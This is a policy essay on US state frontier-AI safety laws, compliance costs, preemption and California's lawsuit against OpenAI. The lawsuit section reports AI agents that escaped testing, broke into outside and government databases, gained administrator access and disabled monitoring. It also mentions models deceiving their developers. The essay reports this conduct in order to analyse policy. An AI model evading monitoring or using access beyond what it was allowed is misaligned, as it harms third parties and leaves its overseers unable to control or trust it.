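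Nobody outside the government knows how many incident reports companies have filed. The Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first yearly summary until 2027. Under the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, the summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A total of zero reports could mean either that no reportable incident had happened or that companies had failed to report one.

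### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI. On November 16, he sued OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees it, in San Francisco Superior Court.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws. One forbids unfair competition, which in California includes unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, an activity that endangers or interferes with the whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's way of testing models is a public nuisance because it could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk.

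Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and told the public that it tested them under strict control. The complaint says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

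The complaint also covers later discoveries that OpenAI's agents had broken into databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases that held health information, and had gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

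Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The company allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

The state wants a court to make OpenAI end the alleged nuisance, change how it operates, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the practices at issue. An order to change how OpenAI operates may matter most because it could govern how the company tests its next models, whereas a fine would punish past conduct.

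OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify when agents act against its instructions or goals. OpenAI also said it would keep working with the attorney general's office.

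If every lab has the same problem, that defense could help OpenAI by making it harder to argue that the company was unusually careless. But it could also hurt OpenAI, because a problem known throughout the industry is easier to foresee, and foreseeability is central to Bonta's case. The state also faces a difficulty, because the known damage is small compared with the dangers it describes. A court will have to decide how far the risk of future attacks can make OpenAI's testing a public nuisance now.

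Some of the allegations in Bonta's complaint against OpenAI overlap with SB 53's duties, although neither the list of laws at the head of the complaint nor the introduction mentions SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and failed to follow its own policies. SB 53 can punish misleading statements if they concern catastrophic risk, and failures to follow policies if those policies are part of a published framework.

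Bonta may have chosen the older laws because they are broader. SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while the state wants to change OpenAI's testing practices and recover its profits. Attorneys general from several states took a similar approach in August, telling OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026)).

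The public also learned of the 80 losses of control through the attorney general's suit, not through an incident report under SB 53. If Bonta wins, companies will have good reason to test more carefully, but mostly because of laws California had long before frontier models existed.

### Two assessments of the first year

The Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* on November 10, six days before the lawsuit. In it, Singer and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step". They argue that because companies have much of the technical expertise, companies should design their own safety practices and government bodies should then check their claims. This arrangement can adapt as AI changes, and the evidence it produces can help lawmakers write better rules.

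Singer and colleagues also say California needs more capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. They think early decisions, such as how much detail a framework must contain and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the state's approach for years.

The authors know the subject well but are not fully independent of it. Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped write the 2025 California report that Wiener based SB 53 on, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. Because they are partly judging their own idea, their call for better incident reporting is more persuasive and their praise for the overall design is somewhat less so.

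SB 53's first year supports the argument for checking AI companies' claims more than it shows that the law can check them. The law gives officials documents to examine, but lawmakers removed the outside audits that would have tested the claims in those documents. The state has mostly had to trust the companies, and checking has been left to a watchdog group, journalists, and investigators whom OpenAI invited.

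In an October report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, John Bailey also favors transparency laws, partly because AI changes quickly. A company can revise its framework within weeks, while a legislature may need a year to amend a statute. Bailey credits the state laws with holding developers to their safety commitments.

Bailey's argument about speed also applies to transparency laws. Lawmakers wrote SB 53's definition of an incident in 2025, and by July 2026 it no longer fit the incidents that mattered. A state that wants a flexible transparency law therefore needs a quick way to update what companies must report, such as the rulemaking power New York gave its new office.

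The claim that these laws hold developers to their commitments is still partly a prediction. SB 53 makes the commitments legally binding, but no court has decided whether OpenAI kept the disputed ones. If companies can win these disputes by pointing to ambiguous wording, they will have little reason to write their commitments clearly.

### What disclosure cannot do

SB 53 lets developers set their own standards, so even a careless company can comply. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) made this criticism days after the law took effect. It argued that the law offers only "disclosure of intent," but managing catastrophic risk also requires proven abilities and verified compliance.

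Disclosure can still change companies' behavior indirectly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that companies may improve a weak framework if a bad score would make it harder to hire researchers or deal with regulators. Investors and business customers can use the same information to judge their own exposure. This pressure works best when the public can read the documents, so it is weaker for incidents and internal use, which companies report confidentially.

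Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A report might describe a software weakness that attackers could exploit, and companies may be more candid if competitors cannot read their reports. But secrecy also causes problems, even within government. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, although those reports may be the most relevant to national security.

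The reports may also contain too little to act on. After the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard it had been for the agents to escape, how OpenAI had noticed, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. A report with the date and a short summary would answer none of these questions, and a state agency without investigative powers could not demand more. Even the attorney general, who has subpoena power, says OpenAI refused to provide detailed answers.

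Badly designed disclosure rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, it can reduce what it must report by testing less. Companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that a company does not suffer for finding a problem.

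California sends incident reports to an emergency management agency, which needs staff who can tell a routine software failure from a sign that a model is evading control. It has begun to hire people with relevant knowledge, including Michael Chen, a researcher who worked on *Trust but Verify*. One such hire will not be enough if the state broadens the definition of an incident and the number of reports grows.

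### The case for a first stage

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that nobody should expect a first law to do everything. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed. Wiener told KQED in July that the law was still strong but the work was not finished. In November, the Governor of California presented mandatory standards as the next step in the same framework.

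Political constraints make this reply more convincing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reviewed bills through June 2026 and found that the most demanding state bills failed, while the ones that became law were modest and followed what the industry already did. The realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been no law. A company that already publishes a framework and has staff working on compliance will also find stricter rules easier to follow.

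But starting with a weaker law also had a downside. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have advanced state AI policy by about two years. That is one person's guess, and companies might have spent part of that time fighting the law in court. Still, SB 1047 would have required outside audits starting in 2026, so auditors might have been examining OpenAI's safety practices the year its agents got out.

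The argument for passing laws in stages also assumes that the first law will produce evidence for the second. So far, much of the evidence behind the new proposals has come from voluntary disclosures and outside investigations. The confidential reports to the state may contain important information, but lawmakers and the public have not yet seen a summary of them.

Some effects would be hard to measure even with full access. Only a few models exceeded the compute threshold in late 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so the first year covers few companies and releases. A year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence about whether a law works, because the events it is meant to prevent should be very rare even without it.

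California's influence is also hard to separate from Europe's. The EU's code of practice for AI developers requires similar frameworks, and companies were preparing for both sets of rules at the same time. OpenAI's May framework covers harmful manipulation, which is in the EU code but is not one of California's catastrophic risks. At least part of the framework therefore came from European rules, and OpenAI might have published something much like it without SB 53.

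Deterrence is even harder to observe. If fear of a fine or a whistleblower led a company to delay a risky model or fix a weak safeguard, the company would have little reason to announce it.

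## Do safety rules slow innovation or drive companies away?

A law that makes a developer hold back a dangerous model may also delay a useful one. Opponents of stronger state laws think this is a serious drawback, and that a state risks more than a country does because companies can easily move to another state. Their argument is fairly weak against the disclosure laws that states have passed so far, which cost large developers little. It is stronger against rules that would make developers wait before releasing a model, or that would cover thousands of businesses instead of a handful.

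### The economic case

While California lawmakers were debating SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) warned in a letter to Senator Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. It quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California." OpenAI also argued that federal rules would do more to keep the United States ahead of China.

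Critics also worried that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups. The bill's opponents included the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back, and partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, is especially worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Its *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) argues that the original developer of such a model cannot oversee every use of it, and that many projects would have to shut down or leave New York if the state held developers responsible for what other people did with their models. CCIA also opposes mandatory audits, which it expects to add costs "without increasing safety".

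Many companies build their products on a few frontier models, so a safety rule that delays one release can hold all of them back. Some of the resulting losses would be invisible. If researchers found a drug a year later than they would have with a better model, the delay would not make the news the way a disaster does. Legislators who hear mainly about visible harms may therefore regulate too much without realizing it.

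### What compliance costs

SB 53 seems to have no published cost estimate. For New York's RAISE Act, Will Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute and opposed the bill, asked several chatbots to read it and estimate the work involved. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for a company's first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year (Rinehart, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, 2025). The chatbots read the June 2025 text, which was stricter than the law Governor Hochul signed.

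Those hours are easy to convert into money. In a separate article, Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, cites hourly rates from about $101 for a lawyer to $395 for an engineer on contract. At the highest rate, the longest first-year estimate comes to:

2,810 hours × $395 ≈ $1.1 million

For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1.1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 19 hours' worth.

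A group on the other side of the debate, which wanted binding rules, reached a similar estimate. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the strictest rules then under discussion for Europe's AI law. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, California's threshold, the estimated cost was about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the investment needed to build it. For a model trained with a hundredth of that computation, the share was 1.34%, because much of the cost is the same whatever the model's size.

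A critic and a supporter of regulation got similar figures, which is somewhat reassuring, though neither had much data. Rinehart calls all such estimates "heroic" and cites a federal review that found one official paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. But even if the true cost of the RAISE Act were ten times the highest estimate, it would be about 2% of revenue for the smallest large developer, and much less for a company like OpenAI.

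Companies would spend some of this money even without state laws, because the EU's code already had requirements similar to many that California was considering. OpenAI (2025) pointed this out when it asked the state to align its rules with Europe's.

These estimates leave out what could be the largest costs. They mostly count staff time and evaluations, not better security, stronger safeguards or revenue lost while a company waits to release a model. They also do not cover the standards and continuous outside testing that California proposed in November 2026.

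### Start-ups and open-weight models

Most start-ups have no duties under these laws because they only use or build on other developers' models. Davis Wright Tremaine distinguishes such companies from the developers that New York's amended act covers. The few start-ups that train their own frontier models have only the lighter duties until their revenue passes $500 million.

Start-ups could still suffer indirectly if developers raised their prices, but a compliance cost of about $1 million is too small to have much effect. It also gives a growing company little reason to keep its revenue below $500 million.

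CCIA also objects that the California and New York laws focus on large developers, when a small company can build an influential and risky model too. That may be true, but the objection is hard to reconcile with concern for start-ups, because extending the laws to small developers would put the cost on the companies least able to pay it.

The argument about open-weight models was a good objection to the RAISE Act's original ban on risky releases, because a developer cannot predict everything strangers will do with a model they download. The current laws have no such ban, and a developer can publish its model's weights if it makes the required disclosures and follows its own safety framework.

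Stronger laws could bring the problem back. If a state required developers to monitor how people use their models, or to be able to switch off every copy, no developer of an open-weight model could comply, which would effectively ban the largest open-weight models. Researchers and start-ups would lose models they can study and adapt for free, but so would anyone who wanted to remove the safeguards. Whether such a ban is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the models are.

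### Delay and competition with China

Delaying a model's release can cost a developer far more than complying with safety rules. If a new model would earn $6 billion a year, each month of delay would postpone $500 million in revenue, more than 400 times the highest estimate for a year of compliance with the RAISE Act. Users would also wait longer for the large benefits that Bommasani and colleagues expect from frontier AI in medicine, clean technology and other fields.

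None of the three state laws makes a developer wait for approval, so they should cause little delay by themselves. Delay matters much more for proposals that would let a state test models before release, order a shutdown or limit AI that builds AI.

The argument that state laws help China also depends on those laws delaying American developers. The laws may not reach Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, but the burden they place on American developers is small. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one funding round in March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Fuel California's Record-Setting Investment Surge* (2026). Spending $1.1 million of that on compliance would not noticeably help a Chinese rival.

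Safety rules might slow innovation if they delay companies by several months. California can make OpenAI wait but not DeepSeek, so American companies could lose their lead during a long pause if Chinese developers are close behind. This is a serious objection to a state cap on automated AI research, but a weak one to incident reports. Safety rules can also protect the American lead if they get companies to guard their models better, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the results of years of work at once.

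### Have companies left California?

AI companies have grown quickly in California since SB 53 took effect. Venture capital investment in California companies reached about $366 billion by August 20, according to PitchBook data reported by The Wall Street Journal and cited by PYMNTS. That was almost double the previous full-year record and more than three times the total for the other 49 states. OpenAI and Anthropic raised more than half of it, but the remaining California companies raised more than all companies in the rest of the country.

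Office leases point the same way. AI companies accounted for 46% of US demand for technology offices by July 2026, and a quarter of that was in one San Francisco district, according to Dina (2026), in *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand*. The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026) attributes the city's busiest leasing market in decades largely to AI start-ups. Anthropic has expanded from 17,000 square feet in 2023 to nearly a million, including a building it has leased for 13 years and will move into during 2027. Kaufman (2026), in *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk*, reports that its staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026. Anthropic would have been unlikely to sign a 13-year lease if it expected state law to drive it out.

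Some businesses have left California or chosen to locate elsewhere. In 2026, Texas overtook California as the state with the most Fortune 500 headquarters, by 57 to 56, according to Altus (2026) in *California loses Fortune 500 crown to Texas as billionaire tax threat looms*. But the Fortune 500 covers every industry, and Altus's account focuses on taxes, not AI laws. New venture capital managers also closed more funds in New York than in the Bay Area for the first time in 20 years, Robbins (2026) reported in December in *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge*. New York has its own frontier AI law, so these managers were probably not trying to escape one.

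Moving would not help a developer much. Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument" because SB 1047 would have applied to any company that served Californians, wherever it had its headquarters (Fortune, 2024). To escape such a law, a company would have to stop serving the state, as Lofgren feared some would. Avoiding the disclosure rules in all three states would mean giving up roughly 40% of the US AI market.

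This record counts against the prediction that any state law on frontier AI would drive the industry out. It does not test OpenAI's original warning, which was about the much stricter SB 1047. Investment might also have grown faster without SB 53, but the law seems very unlikely to have slowed it much, given that the year set a record. A strict cap on AI research could be more likely to drive work away, because a company might be able to move that research to another state and still sell its products in California.

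### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Older technology laws offer better evidence about whether regulation keeps companies from releasing new products. The best-known example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and limits how companies use personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the number of new ones by 47%.

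According to Janßen and colleagues, developers launch an app if they expect its revenue to exceed the cost of making it. GDPR raised that cost and, by restricting targeted advertising, lowered the revenue. Developers usually can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so good apps were lost along with bad ones. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. The researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

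Oxford researchers Kollnig and Binns soon challenged this result in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), pointing out that Google had started its first big purge of outdated apps at about the same time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from Google's store on one day, over a month before GDPR took effect. Apple's store also had to comply with GDPR but had no similar collapse. It lost about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, but it had seen a similar decline before then.

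The purge makes the estimate of a third look much too high, but it cannot explain all the losses. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Kollnig and Binns accept that GDPR may have made some apps unviable. The law probably destroyed some useful products, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many.

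GDPR also seems to have helped big companies. *Privacy & Market Concentration*, a study by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, found that websites used fewer outside technology vendors after the law took effect and that the market for those vendors became 17% more concentrated. Google and Facebook were among the main winners, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness*, a 2023 review of the research.

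These findings apply only partly to laws on frontier models. GDPR covers hobbyists as well as Google and restricts a common way of making money, while SB 53 does neither. A fixed cost that might shut down a small app is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. But success is unpredictable for large companies too. If a state had to approve each model, developers might hold back some experimental ones that could have turned out to be very useful.

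### Colorado's broad law

The closest American parallel to GDPR's wide reach is Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which many called the country's first comprehensive AI law. Developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those used in important decisions about people, would have had to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act would also have required risk management programs and impact assessments, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). A business could therefore have had extensive duties just because it bought software to sort job applications.

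Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act in May 2024 but told lawmakers he worried about its impact on the state's technology industry and urged them to improve it before it took effect. Lawmakers first postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026. After a federal lawsuit, Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce the act that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

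Colorado repealed the act before it took effect. Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described its support as broad and bipartisan. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws and Europe's decision to delay parts of its own.

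Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions. It drops the earlier law's duty of care, risk programs and impact assessments, and relies on notices, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). People who receive an adverse decision can correct wrong information about themselves and, in some cases, ask a person to reconsider. But the privacy group EPIC points out that the law exempts many industries likely to use these tools, and that only the attorney general can enforce it.

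Because the 2024 act never applied, nobody knows what it would have cost or how much discrimination it would have prevented. Its repeal is evidence that broad laws are hard to defend politically. The best guides to the cost are official estimates that Rinehart collected for similar rules in California and for the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule on frontier models.

| Rule | Businesses covered | First-year hours for each | First-year total |
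|---|---|---|---|
| California rule on automated decisions | 13,082 to 52,326 | 240 to 360 | $835 million |
| California rule on privacy risk assessments | 13,082 to 52,326 | 120 | $207 million |
| Proposed federal reporting rule for frontier AI | At most 15 | About 333 | 5,000 hours, or about $2 million at $395 an hour |

The hours per company are similar, but the totals differ enormously because the broad rules cover many more businesses. Industry groups called the federal figure far too low, but even if it were ten times higher, the total would be about $20 million.

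A narrow law is also easier to enforce. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on requiring developers to make a formal argument that their models are safe, notes that a rule for a few well-resourced developers imposes costs on companies that can afford them. Regulators can also review each company's work faster and more thoroughly. Colorado's attorney general would have had to deal with employers, lenders and many other businesses that had never thought of themselves as AI companies.

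Two of Colorado's problems could still affect laws on frontier models. The first is vague wording. Colorado's "reasonable care" standard is vague, and so was the "unreasonable risk" standard in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, even though those bills covered fewer companies. The second is powerful opposition, which even a narrow law can attract, because frontier developers have more money for lawyers and lobbyists than most of the businesses Colorado tried to regulate.

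### When is a rule worth its cost?

A simple calculation helps compare these costs with the possible benefits. Suppose that a safety rule costs $50 million a year in total. That is generous for a disclosure law. SB 53's main duties fall on about five companies, and at $1.1 million each they would pay $5.5 million. The rule breaks even when:

annual cost = reduction in the yearly chance of disaster × damage from the disaster

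For a disaster that would do $1 billion in damage, the required reduction is $50 million ÷ $1 billion, or 5 percentage points. Larger disasters require much smaller reductions.

| Damage from the disaster | Reduction needed in its yearly chance | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5 percentage points | 1 in 20 |
| $10 billion | 0.5 points | 1 in 200 |
| $100 billion | 0.05 points | 1 in 2,000 |
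| $1 trillion | 0.005 points | 1 in 20,000 |

A rule can reduce the annual chance of a $1 billion disaster by 5 percentage points only if that chance is already at least 5%. Few skeptics would accept that it is so high, since no AI disaster of that size has happened. Someone who expects AI accidents to stay small could therefore reasonably reject the rule. But if they thought a $1 trillion disaster was possible, they could justify the rule by believing only that it would make such a disaster very slightly less likely.

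The two sides can agree about compliance costs and still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how likely a disaster is. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year. If the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 1 in 1,000, the rule pays for itself by preventing one in twenty of those disasters. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, even a perfectly effective rule would save an average of only $10 million a year, a fifth of its cost. There is currently no good way to tell which probability is closer to the truth.

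They also disagree about whether the rules work. Rinehart, like some others, sees access to materials as the real danger with weapons, and he doubts that making a model safer does much to stop someone determined to misuse it. If that is right, a law on AI models might reduce the risk by less than 1 in 20,000. Safety advocates reply that developers control the models and can catch problems early, which OpenAI and Anthropic failed to do in 2026. This arithmetic could justify almost any rule if the assumed disaster were large enough, so advocates still need to explain how a particular rule would prevent one.

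The calculation counts deaths only as damage in dollars, and it treats one $1 trillion disaster as no worse than a thousand $1 billion ones. Many people would pay extra to avoid a disaster that a society might not recover from. But the calculation also leaves out the benefits of AI that a rule would postpone if it caused delays. If delays raised a rule's cost to $5 billion a year, it would have to prevent an average of five $1 billion disasters a year to break even. For a $1 trillion disaster, it would have to reduce the yearly chance by half a percentage point, 100 times the reduction needed for the $50 million rule.

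## Should the states act, or only Washington?

Many people who accept that AI needs safety rules think only the federal government should write them. A frontier developer can easily follow one state's disclosure law, but following fifty different ones could be hard. Leaving the rules to Washington would make sense if Congress had passed a strong law, but it has passed none on catastrophic risk, and the three state laws are so similar that a company can follow all of them at once. The argument for federal control is stronger when a state sets safety standards or orders shutdowns, because these could affect people who have no vote in that state.

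### The case for a single rule

If every state regulated AI separately, a developer could face fifty sets of rules for a single model, and a strict rule in one large state could limit what people in other states get. In November 2025 President Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, as Jung recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026).

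About one in nine Americans lives in California. If a state law there delayed the release of a new AI model, people in Ohio might have to wait too, although they cannot vote out the lawmakers who passed it.

The federal government also has classified information about biological weapons that states lack, so a state official might be unable to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen was dangerous. Only Washington can negotiate with China over AI. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets some developers voluntarily share frontier models with the federal government before release, for national security and cybersecurity checks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

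Congress has set national policy for other industries, sometimes leaving room for more than one rule. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that when Congress deregulated airlines, it also barred states from regulating their prices, routes and services. The Clean Air Act restricts what states can do about emissions, but it lets California seek permission to set stricter rules for new cars, which other states can then copy.

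### The case for letting states act

Congress decided on a national policy for airlines and cars before it restricted the states. It has not done that for frontier AI, so blocking state laws now would leave the public relying mostly on voluntary promises and older laws not written with AI in mind.

States can also try out ideas that Congress may later adopt. Illinois lawmakers passed the first requirement for outside audits in May 2026. The next month, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress proposed more frequent audits. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's rules on frontier models closely followed those of California, New York and Illinois, though the timing of the audit proposals doesn't prove that Congress copied Illinois.

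Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic version of this argument in 1932, when he described a state as a laboratory that could try new policies without endangering the rest of the country. The comparison is imperfect for frontier models because a California rule can change a product in every state. Still, if California required a safety report that turned out to be useless, other states would lose very little, whereas a badly judged shutdown order would do them much more harm.

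State officials can also act when federal officials choose not to. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the attorneys general of eight states filed coordinated lawsuits on October 14, 2026, accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. They relied on general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, which most proposals for a federal AI law would leave in place.

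### Do the state laws conflict?

Two laws contradict each other if a company cannot obey both. More often, laws differ, and the company can obey both at some extra cost. People who warn about a "patchwork" of state laws often treat conflicts and differences as the same problem.

The three frontier laws differ but do not appear to contradict each other. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline. A framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy the other two states, and no state forbids the audit that Illinois requires. The extra cost comes mostly from duplication, since a large developer has to register in two states on different schedules and send similar reports to three sets of officials. This is a nuisance, but the earlier cost estimates suggest a company with $500 million in revenue can afford it.

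Laws on how businesses use AI differ more. In Colorado, people who receive an adverse decision from an automated tool will be able to ask for human review. California goes further by requiring businesses to let people opt out of such tools, while Connecticut's law focuses on employment, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). An employer hiring in all three states could give everyone the strongest version of each right, but it would have to redesign its hiring process. The patchwork argument is therefore stronger for these laws than for frontier laws, though much of the political fight is now about frontier laws.

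Stronger state laws on frontier AI could contradict one another. One state might require developers to keep users' conversations for safety auditors to examine, while another might require developers to delete the same conversations to protect privacy. One state's shutdown order could also affect people in other states. If California ordered a developer to switch off a model everywhere, a hospital in Texas that relied on it would lose access, and Texas officials would have had no say in the decision.

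### Congress rejects a moratorium

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can block a state AI law by statute.

In 2025, Republicans tried to use President Trump's main tax and spending bill to stop states from enforcing most laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The moratorium would have lasted ten years, or five under a compromise that failed. EPIC notes that 40 attorneys general opposed the moratorium, including Colorado's, although Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported it.

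In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Opposition was less complete than the vote suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But the moratorium had a serious weakness: it would have blocked state laws without putting federal safety rules in their place.

House Republican leaders then tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill but gave up in early December. President Trump turned to an executive order instead.

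### What an executive order can do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The same order put Virginia's broadband money at risk. The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. The Commerce Department must review state laws and refer those it considers too burdensome to the task force.

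The order did not cancel any state law. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that state laws remain in force unless someone successfully challenges them in court or Congress preempts them. The president can order federal lawyers to sue California, but a judge decides whether California's law survives. The president's power to withhold money is also limited, because Congress controls federal spending and a court can stop an agency from adding conditions that Congress did not allow.

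The order can still influence states that would rather avoid a lawsuit or a loss of funding. Colorado is the best example, but the evidence is mixed. LexBlog points out that the effort to rewrite the state's AI law began long before the order, and that business pressure was the main influence on the changes. Federal pressure seems to have sped up the final negotiations and strengthened the political case for a narrower law.

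In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a minimal national standard. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that it also wanted Congress to preserve some state powers. So even the administration accepted that it needed Congress to do this.

### The Great American AI Act

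On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have barred states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In return, large developers would have had federal duties stricter than state law in several ways.

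The table compares the draft with the state laws, based mainly on the analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum.

| | State frontier laws | June 2026 federal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest developer with any duties | No minimum revenue | More than $50 million in revenue |
| Catastrophe must come from a single incident | Yes | No |
| Most incidents count only after actual harm | Yes | No |
| A model that deceives its developer can count as an incident | Yes | No |
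| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days |
| Outside audit | Every year, in Illinois only | Every six months, by a licensed organization |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, rising to $3 million in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |

The draft might have closed one of the largest gaps in the state laws. It did not require actual harm, so a developer might have had to report stolen model weights before anyone got hurt. The daily fines could also have been much higher, so a developer that hid an incident for 30 days could have owed $30 million.

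The audits would also have gone further than Illinois's. Licensed organizations would have judged whether the company's safeguards were adequate for catastrophic risks, as well as checking compliance, and a federal official could have ordered extra audits after an incident.

But the draft would have weakened some protections. New Yorkers would have lost the 72-hour deadline, and developers would no longer have had to report models that deceive them. Most of the three states' frontier laws would have stopped applying to model development, although state attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules. The draft appears to have been written to override these laws, although the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not. A document from Trahan's office listed them among the laws the bill would "federalize", and the bill did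 not distinguish this from preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Safety advocates objected mainly to preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought the draft offered too little protection to justify blocking the states.

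People who wanted fewer rules also had reasons to dislike Obernolte's new draft. He had supported the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked far more state laws and required almost nothing of developers. The draft would have blocked only state laws on AI development, let states regulate it again after three years, and required more frequent audits than any state does. The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should not pass the draft as written, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

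The line between development and use would also have been hard to draw. A state could probably have kept a rule on how companies offer chatbots to children, but a court might have treated it as a rule on development if it required a developer to train the chatbot differently.

### From a ceiling to a floor

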